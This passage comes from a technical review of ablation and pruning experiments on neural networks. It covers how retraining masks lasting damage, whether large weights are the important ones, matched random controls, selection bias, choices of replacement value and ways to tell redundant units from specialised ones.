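
The speed of the recovery suggests that much of what the network had learned was still there. VGG-19 needed only one pass through the training data, while training an ImageNet network from random weights typically takes about 90. All its other layers were intact, and the damaged layer's surviving filters may have carried useful information that later layers had not been using. Part of the recovery may also have come from batch normalisation, since ordinary retraining updates the stored averages and spreads as well as the weights. Saikumar and Varghese restored most of a ResNet-152's accuracy by updating those values alone. Meyes and colleagues updated the weights and the stored values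 together, so their results do not separate these explanations.

In *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration*, Moore, Wilms and colleagues (2023) found an even larger gap between immediate and lasting damage. They used a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 as a rough model of a brain losing its connections. In each round, they zeroed a random 20% of the remaining weights across the whole network, then retrained it for three epochs.

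| Share of weights removed | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | – |
| 20% | 10.0% | 92.4% |
| 83.2% | about 10% | 87.4% |
| 96.5% | about 10% | 77.6% |

The first round reduced accuracy to chance, so the network depended on the removed weights before retraining. Retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy, but the resulting 92.4% does not show that a fifth of the weights had been redundant.

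Spare capacity does not fully explain this recovery. Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment on a compressed version of the network that had 8.5% of the original weights and 93.3% accuracy. Its accuracy also fell to chance after the first round, but still recovered to 89.6% after the network had lost almost half of its weights.

Retraining can also change the kind of mistakes a network makes. Jarvis and Klar (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, deleted neurons one after another from a simple network that had learned the features of various objects, retraining it as they went. The network then made errors typical of semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. For instance, it confused objects from different categories. The researchers conclude that relearning was necessary to produce these errors in their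 network. Mistakes made after retraining may therefore reflect how the network adapted more than what the missing units did.

Further training also changes an undamaged network, so Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, gave an intact vision transformer the same extra training as the pruned ones. The extra training alone changed several measures of what individual neurons respond to about as much as pruning did. Meyes and colleagues did not include this control. If extra training would also have improved the intact VGG-19, their comparison with its original accuracy slightly understates the lasting damage.

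### Retraining hides which filters were removed

Engineers often judge a ranking of filters by the network's accuracy after pruning and retraining. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, tested whether the ranking matters. They removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the filters in each pruned layer, either at random or starting with those ranked least important. The best of their six rankings for VGG-16 used the total size of each filter's weights. The table compares this ranking with random removal on ImageNet, after retraining with a tenth of the data.

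| Share of filters removed | VGG-16, random | VGG-16, smallest first | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 59.3% | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| 75% | 41.5% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 61.0% |

In ResNet-50, with one layer pruned in each of the 16 blocks, random removal did slightly better than removal by ranking. In VGG-16 it did slightly worse, though with the full training data the difference at 50% removal shrank to less than 1 point. The networks also recovered about as fast after random removal. The immediate damage was similar too, except in VGG-16's first four layers, where removing the smallest filters did less harm. These layers are narrow, so the choice of filters probably matters more there.

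Accuracy after retraining is thus a poor indicator of which filters the original network needed. However, all six rankings were meant to find dispensable filters, and Mittal and colleagues never removed the most important ones first. Their results do not show whether retraining could restore accuracy after the removal of a critical subset, such as the 30 filters in Inception-v3.

### Large weights and important weights

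Pruning weights by size is based on the assumption that large weights matter most. Chen and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes.

Their first experiment was the comparison of rankings described earlier, in which the top tenth of weights by size and the top tenth by accuracy lost overlapped by at most about 25%. In another test, a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices had an overlap of 42%, although its accuracy was only about 55%.

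The low overlap is partly a measurement problem. The test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of one image, or 0.017 percentage points. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and removing just one would usually change the answer on few images or none. The ranking by accuracy lost must therefore contain many ties, which push the overlap towards the 10% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that single-weight effects are close to noise in large networks and that the ranking is most reliable for LeNet.

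The figures for the lower tenths are harder to interpret. By the paper's formula, the ten overlaps must average 100% because the complete rankings contain the same weights, but every value the paper reports for the two image sets is far lower. The researchers probably calculated something else for these intervals, though the formula causes no problem for the top tenth.

In their second experiment, they changed a tenth of the weights at a time, either by adding or subtracting a fixed amount or by multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor. The table gives the loss of accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

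| Disturbance | Largest tenth of weights | Second tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 45.2 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| Subtracting | 38.4 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Multiplying | 74.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Dividing | 79.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The paper gives these losses in percentage points, but they are more likely percentages of the original accuracy, because it reports a loss of 72 points for the same network on Mini-ImageNet, where its accuracy chart only goes up to about 40%. The comparison between the columns holds either way.

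Multiplying and dividing change large weights the most. Multiplying by 1.5 changes a weight of 0.2 by 0.1, but a weight of 0.002 by only 0.001. Chen and colleagues therefore consider adding and subtracting a fairer comparison. Disturbing the largest tenth of the weights in this way still did five to seven times as much damage as disturbing a random tenth, so large weights seem more sensitive as a group. As with reversing signs, though, a wrong value can do harm that a missing weight would not.

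The random tenth is also an imperfect control, because it is spread over the layers in proportion to the number of weights in each, while the largest weights may be concentrated in a few layers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a stricter control for a language model. It compares 1,000 chosen weights with 1,000 random ones that have the same distribution over the model's weight matrices and over ten bands of magnitude within each matrix. To test the effect of magnitude itself, Chen and colleagues would need to match only the distribution over layers.

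### Lasting damage near the top 0.1%

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero, held them there and retrained the rest for 20 passes. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights, and sometimes exceeded their original accuracy.

The paper is inconsistent about how bad the exception was. According to its abstract, accuracy after retraining was 10% to 20% below the original. According to the main text, both ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance, and did not recover, while LeNet dropped markedly but stayed above chance. If the main text is right, the abstract's range cannot describe the ResNets on CIFAR-10, though it might describe LeNet.

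When the researchers divided the largest tenth of the weights into narrower bands, removing a band around the top 0.1% (about 11,000 weights in ResNet-18) caused almost all the lasting damage in the ResNets. The networks recovered almost fully from losing the other bands, so most of the largest weights were replaceable. This is better evidence than the overlap against using size to measure importance, because it does not depend on ranking millions of tiny effects.

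It is less clear why the narrow band matters so much. Chen and colleagues suggest that its weights sit at critical points in the network's pathways, but acknowledge that removing the largest weights may take away a substantial part of the network's capacity. They report no variance estimates or significance tests, and the original accuracies were modest.

When removing a small share of a network's weights drops its accuracy to chance, lost capacity is unlikely to be the reason. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 80% of its convolutional weights removed before training, and it still reached about 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for the full network. A network that loses only a tenth or a thousandth of its weights should therefore have plenty of capacity left.

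The position of the missing weights could matter much more. ResNet-18's standard first layer has only 9,408 weights, and every image passes through it. Galil and colleagues found that the largest weights are mostly in early layers. If the band contained nearly all of the first layer's weights, retraining the remaining weights could not restore the missing input.

Another possibility is that the removed weights included the scale factors of batch normalisation, which multiply each feature map. These factors are trained and usually start at 1, much larger than typical filter weights, so they would be near the top of any ranking by size that included them. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, about 0.04% of its weights, and ResNet-50 has 26,560, about 0.1%. Holding them all at zero would make every feature map the same for every image, and accuracy would stay at chance however long the retraining lasted.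 LeNet has no batch normalisation, which would fit its milder loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues define their weights as entries of filters and exclude biases, but they do not say how they treated the scale factors. A count of the removed weights by layer and type would show whether scale factors were among them.

### Lost content or a network that is hard to train

A network that has not recovered after 20 passes might recover after 200. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* that a short retraining period can be misleading. They trained a ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes and removed the smallest 95% of the filters in the first convolutional layer of every block. The intact network's accuracy was 84.6%. The table lists the learning rate at the start of retraining.

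| Training of the reduced network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 passes, learning rate 0.0001 | 29.9% |
| The same with 60 more passes | 60.7% |
| The same with 270 more passes | 70.8% |
| The same with 1,485 more passes | 78.2% |
| 30 passes, learning rate 0.01 | 75.2% |
| From random weights, 120 passes | 76.7% |

After 30 passes at the low learning rate, the lasting damage seemed to be 55 points. Enough training reduced it to 6 points, and a higher learning rate achieved most of that recovery within the original 30 passes. The removal had made the network slower to train, which Wang and colleagues call damaged trainability. The amount of lasting damage measured therefore depends on the training schedule. Chen and colleagues used only one schedule, with a learning rate of 0.0001, so they cannot rule out that their ResNets needed a different one.

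The number of weights left does not determine how well a network recovers, either. When Moore and colleagues had reduced both versions of their VGG-19 to about 0.7 million weights, the original recovered to 77.6% after 15 rounds of random damage, and the compressed version recovered to 88.1% after four.

Training the reduced network from scratch is a more direct test. The experimenter keeps the same units or weights at zero, gives the others new random values and trains them fully. If this network learns the task, the remaining connections are sufficient, and the damaged network failed because of its starting values. If it also fails, the remaining connections are insufficient.

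Liu and colleagues compared retraining with training from scratch for several pruning methods. In a ResNet-34 with some of its filters removed, retraining gave 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet and training from scratch gave 73.0%, compared with 73.3% for the full network. Across the filter-pruning methods, training from scratch generally did at least as well as retraining, given enough computation. So a good result after removing filters and retraining does not show that the surviving filters had held anything essential. Retraining did better on ImageNet when individual weights were removed. A ResNet-50 without 60% of its convolutional weights reached 76.1% after retraining, but only 74.9% from scratch, even with twice the usual number of passes through the training data.

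Later comparisons disagree about whether retraining or training from scratch is better. Wang and colleagues found that retraining with a higher learning rate could beat training from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) lists conflicting results but finds in its own tests that retraining generally works better. These disagreements are mostly about a few points of accuracy, so they matter little for the ResNets of Chen and colleagues, where the test would only have to distinguish a working network from one at chance.

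The following tests would help to explain such a failure.

| Test on the damaged network | What a recovery would mean |
|---|---|
| Re-estimate the normalisation values and change no weights | The later layers were receiving signals on an unfamiliar scale |
| Retrain for longer or with a higher learning rate | The damage had made the network slow to train |
| Train the reduced network from scratch | The remaining connections can learn the task, but not easily from the damaged state |
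| Return some of the removed weights to their original values, without retraining | The network had been using what those weights held |

Zhang ran a version of the last test on the vision transformer. Zhang removed 70% of its weights, then restored some of the removed weights in the part of the network that a given class depended on. This undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did. Zhang did not retrain the network, so relearning could not have contributed to the recovery.

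If the reduced ResNets learned CIFAR-10 from scratch, the content of the missing weights would not be irreplaceable, since the reduced network could learn it from the same training images as the original. If training from scratch failed too, the experimenter could remove the same number of random weights from the same layers and train again. If the network then learned the task after random removal but not after losing the largest weights, those particular connections would be indispensable, whatever values they had held.

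## How to tell redundancy from specialisation in ablation results

Specialisation describes how narrow a unit's function is, and redundancy describes how many units can supply that function, so a unit can be both specialised and redundant. For example, a network might have three filters that respond to zebra stripes, any one of which is enough to recognise a zebra. Each filter is specialised, but also redundant because either of the other two can replace it. A first-layer filter that helps with every class and has no substitute is neither specialised nor redundant.

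Ranking units by selectivity can fail to distinguish redundancy from specialisation. Amjad and colleagues describe a layer in which one class is so easy to recognise that all the highest-scoring units favour it. Keeping only the most selective units would keep many specialists for that class, most of them redundant, and might remove the only units that tell the other classes apart.

A unit can be specialised for a feature without being specialised for a class. For example, a filter that responds only to edges at one angle may help with nearly every class. Amjad and colleagues cite a study by Ukita in which removing such filters from early layers hurt a network's performance more than removing filters with no preferred angle. A network can therefore depend heavily on specialised features even if class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance.

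### Ten classes and two units

Suppose a network recognises ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy on each. Removing a specialist unit that has no backup lowers accuracy on its class from 90% to 30%. That class makes up a tenth of the images, so overall accuracy falls by 6 points. The table gives the overall losses, in percentage points, for three arrangements of two units, A and B.

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
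|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists for two different classes | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 − 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Two copies of one specialist | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 − 0 − 0 = +6 |
| Two general units, both needed | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 − 30 − 30 = −30 |

In the last row, losing either unit costs every class 30 points, and losing the other as well makes no further difference.

The single-unit losses alone are misleading in every row except the first. For the two copies, they add up to zero, but removing both causes a loss of 6 points. For the two general units, they add up to 60 points, but removing both causes a loss of only 30.

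The same drop in overall accuracy can also have several explanations. A 6-point drop could mean a loss of 60 points on one of ten classes or 6 points on each, and only per-class accuracies distinguish a specialist from a unit that contributes a little to every class. If accuracy doesn't drop, the unit could be a specialist with a backup or one the network doesn't use. Removing the unit and its suspected backup together distinguishes these cases, unless a third copy still prevents any drop.

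An incomplete backup still gives a positive interaction. If each copy can make up for 70% of the other's function, removing one lowers accuracy on the class by 18 points and overall accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing both reduces overall accuracy by 6 points, so the interaction is 6 − 1.8 − 1.8 = +2.4 points.

These interactions are calculated from accuracy to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real network, doing the same calculation with score margins helps to rule out unrelated units that only look like duplicates.

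### Finding a fair random group

A fair random group has to match the chosen group in activity as well as in layer. The experimenter can divide each layer's units into bands by activity and randomly draw as many units from each band as the chosen group contains from that band.

Units are harder to match by activity than by layer because the scale of a unit's output is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten then leaves the network's output unchanged.

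*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this property to test pruning scores. It rescales the 256 units in the last hidden layer of a small CIFAR-10 network by random factors between 0.01 and 100, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Before and after the rescaling, it ranks the units by how much their outputs vary and keeps the top half. The number of units in both top halves, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.346, compared with about 0.333 for two random halves. The rescaling had thus changed the ranking almost completely.

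A score that also includes outgoing weights avoids the problem. Asiaee multiplied the variance of each unit's output by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, and ranking units by this product gave exactly the same selection both times. A fair random group should therefore match the strength of the signal that units send to the next layer, not just the size of their outputs. The test used extreme factors, so the error from matching raw outputs is probably smaller in a normally trained network.

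Matching doesn't work if the critical units are the only ones in a narrow layer that send strong signals, because no comparable units are left for the control group. The experiment then cannot separate the effect of a strong signal from the effect of what the units detect.

### Why the worst of many groups looks worse than it is

Experimenters who search for groups of neurons whose removal damages the network usually test many groups and report the most damaging one. Some of the damage measured for that group is due to chance, because removing it happened to hurt accuracy more on those particular test images than it would on others.

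Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 groups, and removing any one of them lowers the network's true accuracy by 2 points. The network gets 3% of images wrong that it used to get right, and 1% right that it used to get wrong. With 1,000 test images, the measured drop has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the groups affect different images, the largest of the 1,000 measured drops will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Removing that group will seem to lower accuracy by 4 points, twice the true drop.

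Measuring the same group on new images would bring the estimate back to about 2 points. Using more images also helps, since with 10,000 the worst group would appear to cause a drop of only about 2.6 points. A search that adds one unit at a time selects again at every step, so the exaggeration can build up.

This kind of selection is far too weak to explain a loss as large as the 66 points in Inception-v3, but it could easily explain a one- or two-point difference between a chosen group and the average random group.

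### Several networks and more than one measure

Repeating the random draws in one network shows how much groups of units differ, but not whether another network would behave the same way. For example, the error bars on the shuffled-label curves of Morcos and colleagues show variation across ten removal orders, not across networks.

Unit 12 in one network has no particular counterpart in another, so the experimenter has to repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of units, in each network. If the chosen and control groups were equally damaging to ablate, the chosen group would still do more harm in all of five networks about once in 32 experiments, so five consistent results are only moderately strong evidence. The networks also need separate random starts, because copies fine-tuned from the same network share most of what they learned.

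Asiaee pruned part of a vision transformer with six methods at three levels, retrained it, and measured accuracies between 84.5% and 85.3%. Random pruning gave the highest of the 18 results, and each result came from a single run, so Asiaee treats the ranking of the methods as unreliable.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the network's answer does. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same. The usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. But a few confident mistakes can dominate the average loss, so a rise in loss without a fall in accuracy may come from a small number of images.

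Asiaee compared two ways of choosing which units to keep in networks for handwritten digits, and found a difference that accuracy alone would have missed. Each reduced network had to reproduce the original's behaviour while some of the kept units received outputs from a different image. The two methods did not differ significantly in how often the reduced network gave the original's answer, but did in how closely it matched the original's probabilities.

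An experimenter can also measure how far the ablated network's predictions are from the intact network's predictions rather than from the correct labels, as Li and Janson do. If removing a unit corrects as many answers as it spoils, accuracy stays the same but this distance rises. The distance therefore shows how much the unit affects the network's behaviour, not just how much it helps accuracy.

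### Zero, the average or the best constant

The measured damage also depends on what replaces a unit's output. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, replacing outputs with their averages did more harm than replacing them with zeros, but Amjad and colleagues found no general rule. In their networks for classifying images of digits and clothing, the choice made very little difference in the first hidden layer and more in the second.

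Replacing an ablated unit's output with zero can be better or worse than replacing it with the average, depending on the values the unit normally produces. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 0 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest, so its average is 1, a value it never produces. If the next layer treats any value above 0.5 as a sign that the feature is present, the average gives a false signal on 90% of images, whereas zero gives a wrong one on only 10%. Zero is worse for a unit whose output always lies between 4 and 6, because it is far outside that range, while the average of 5 is close to normal.

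Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the image, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing makes the network treat the image as a different one or gives it a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes the value that belongs to the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

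To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M<sub>a</sub>(x), M(x)).

M(x) is the intact network's output for input x, M<sub>a</sub>(x) is its output when the component is fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant a. If the replacement value is drawn at random, for instance, the average loss is an average of the losses for the possible constants, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that.

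Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on 156 components of GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences in which the model must choose between two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the component's output with zeros, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with an average. For a typical component, at least two thirds of the damage measured with averages therefore came from spoofing rather than from lost information.

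The proportion may be smaller in a convolutional network, because fitting a single constant for each filter leaves much less to optimise. The components in GPT-2-small were attention heads and blocks of neurons, whose outputs consist of many numbers, and the researchers fitted separate constants for different positions in the text.

Fitting the constant is a form of selection, so it needs separate data too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace computations inside language models, starts from the average and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps. It checks the loss on held-out examples every 50 steps and stops if the loss hasn't improved for 150 steps.

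In some cases the average is already the best constant. The output of a unit in the last hidden layer enters the class scores only through a weighted sum, and the average then minimises the mean squared change in those scores. For other units, Asiaee derives an approximation that holds for small changes:

c = (Σh<sub>s</sub>a<sub>s</sub> − Σg<sub>s</sub>) / Σh<sub>s</sub>.

Here a<sub>s</sub> is the unit's output on image s, and g<sub>s</sub> and h<sub>s</sub> are the slope and curvature of the loss as that output changes. If every slope is zero and every curvature is the same, c is the ordinary average of the unit's outputs. Otherwise, images with higher curvature count for more.

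Asiaee found that constants fitted one unit at a time could work badly together, and that refitting them jointly reduced the problem. If the experimenter reuses the single-unit constants when removing both units, this mismatch adds to the damage measured for the pair, and the resulting positive interaction looks like redundancy.

Training with dropout can also reduce spoofing. Dropout often sets units to zero during training, so a zero comes to signal missing information. This could explain why zeros were the milder choice in the dropout networks of Amjad and colleagues. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also tends to spread computation across more components, which changes the redundancy being measured.

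The safest approach is to report the damage from replacing a unit's output with zero, with its average and with a fitted constant. Large damage in all three cases is strong evidence that the network depends on the unit's information. If the damage is large with zero but small with a fitted constant, the network mainly depends on the unit's output staying at a suitable level.

### Two groups and two tasks

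Neuropsychologists have a stronger test of specialisation, called a double dissociation. Damage to one group of neurons, A, impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to another group, B, impairs Y but not X. The first result alone might only mean that X is more fragile than Y, but that would not explain why damage to B impairs Y and leaves X intact.

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in the networks' design required it.

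*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* gives detailed figures for a similar test. The researchers used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet images without labels, and trained a classifier on its outputs. On average, the classifier's top five predictions included the correct category for 61.5% of images. They then identified the units in each layer that were selective for faces, scenes, bodies or written words, and set the outputs of all units of one kind to zero.

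Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten categories it affected most, while removing the scene units raised accuracy on those ten by 2.4 points. The other kinds of unit showed similar dissociations. Across all 1,000 categories, the losses from removing face units and scene units were correlated at −0.21, so the two groups supported different categories.

The most affected categories included seat belts and several dog breeds. ImageNet has no category for faces, so the units' response to faces only partly describes what they did for this classifier.

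The researchers also used one set of images to identify the ten worst-hit categories and another to measure their losses. This guards against selection bias, which could be large with only 50 validation images per category.

For comparison, they removed the same number of random units from each layer, and the losses no longer varied meaningfully between categories. They did not match the groups by activity. Higher activity could make removing the selective units more damaging overall, but would not by itself explain why removing face units and removing scene units affect different categories.

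A double dissociation shows that two groups matter to different tasks, but not that each serves only one. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites research showing that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can be misleading about causes. Hidden backups could be one reason. For example, group A might contribute to both face and object recognition, with a third group able to replace its contribution to objects. Removing A would then harm only face recognition, and the experimenter would need to remove the third group too to discover A's role in object recognition.

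The test also does not measure redundancy within a group, because removing all the face units removes any that back one another up. In the ten-class example, separate specialists show a double dissociation when the experimenter removes one unit at a time, but duplicated specialists show none until the experimenter removes both copies. The lack of a double dissociation in single-unit tests is therefore weak evidence against specialisation.

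### Dividing up the information

Another approach is to measure what units have in common before removing anything. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two units carry about the class into redundant information (R), which either unit supplies, unique information (U), which only one of them supplies, and synergistic information (S), which is available only from both together. With Y for the class and I for mutual information, the parts have to satisfy

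I(A; Y) = R + U<sub>A</sub>

I(B; Y) = R + U<sub>B</sub>

I(A and B; Y) = R + U<sub>A</sub> + U<sub>B</sub> + S.

Exact copies have only redundant information, while two units that are informative only together have only synergistic information.

Amjad and colleagues suggest using the decomposition to rank units by importance. Units that carry only redundant information would rank low. The ranking might give more weight to unique information in deep layers and to synergistic information in early ones.

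Their digit networks give a reason to expect this difference between layers. Individual units in the second layer were more informative about the class than those in the first, but the second layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the class than the first, because all its input comes from the first. Since both layers have 100 units, the second probably has more overlap between units, less information that depends on combinations of units, or both.

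The three equations have four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives S − R, the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the size of either. Separating them requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

The choice of definition can change the result considerably. In the earlier example of an output that is on only when two independent inputs are both on, each input alone provides 0.311 bits, and the two together provide 0.811. If the definition treats all of the 0.311 bits as redundant, the synergy is 0.5 bits. If it treats independent inputs as having no redundancy, each has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 bits.

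The number of parts also grows quickly, from four for two units to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Estimating them requires a lot of data, since 20 on-off units have about a million possible combinations of states, and a test set of 10,000 images can include at most 1% of them.

Even a perfect decomposition would describe the information that units carry without showing which of it later layers use, so it can support an ablation experiment but cannot replace it.

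### What each pattern of results allows

The table assumes that the experimenter has measured the damage on new images and in several trained networks.

| Pattern | Likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no loss from either unit alone, a clear loss from both | The units back each other up | Unrelated units that both add to the correct class's lead; check the score margin |
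| No loss from either unit or from both | The network does not use them | A further backup; remove larger groups |
| Each unit harms a different class, and the losses add up | Separate specialists | Other roles that backups hide |
| Each unit does great harm alone, and removing both does little more | Joint dependence | Accuracy has already reached its floor, or the units' signals normally cancel |
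| Small overall loss, large loss on one class | A specialist without a full backup | A fragile class; compare with matched random units |
| Flat random ablation curve, steep targeted curve | Most groups are dispensable, but a critical subset exists | The chosen units' layer or activity; use matched random groups |
| Large loss with zeros, small loss with a fitted constant | The network needs a suitable signal level more than the unit's information | A constant fitted too closely to a few images |
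| Two groups, each harming a different task | The groups are specialised | Contributions to the other task that backups hide |
| A new classifier can read the class from a group, but removing the group does no harm | The information is present but the network does not need this copy | A backup elsewhere that the network would use |
| Accuracy falls after removal and returns after retraining | The remaining units can learn the function | Corrected normalisation values, with little new learning |
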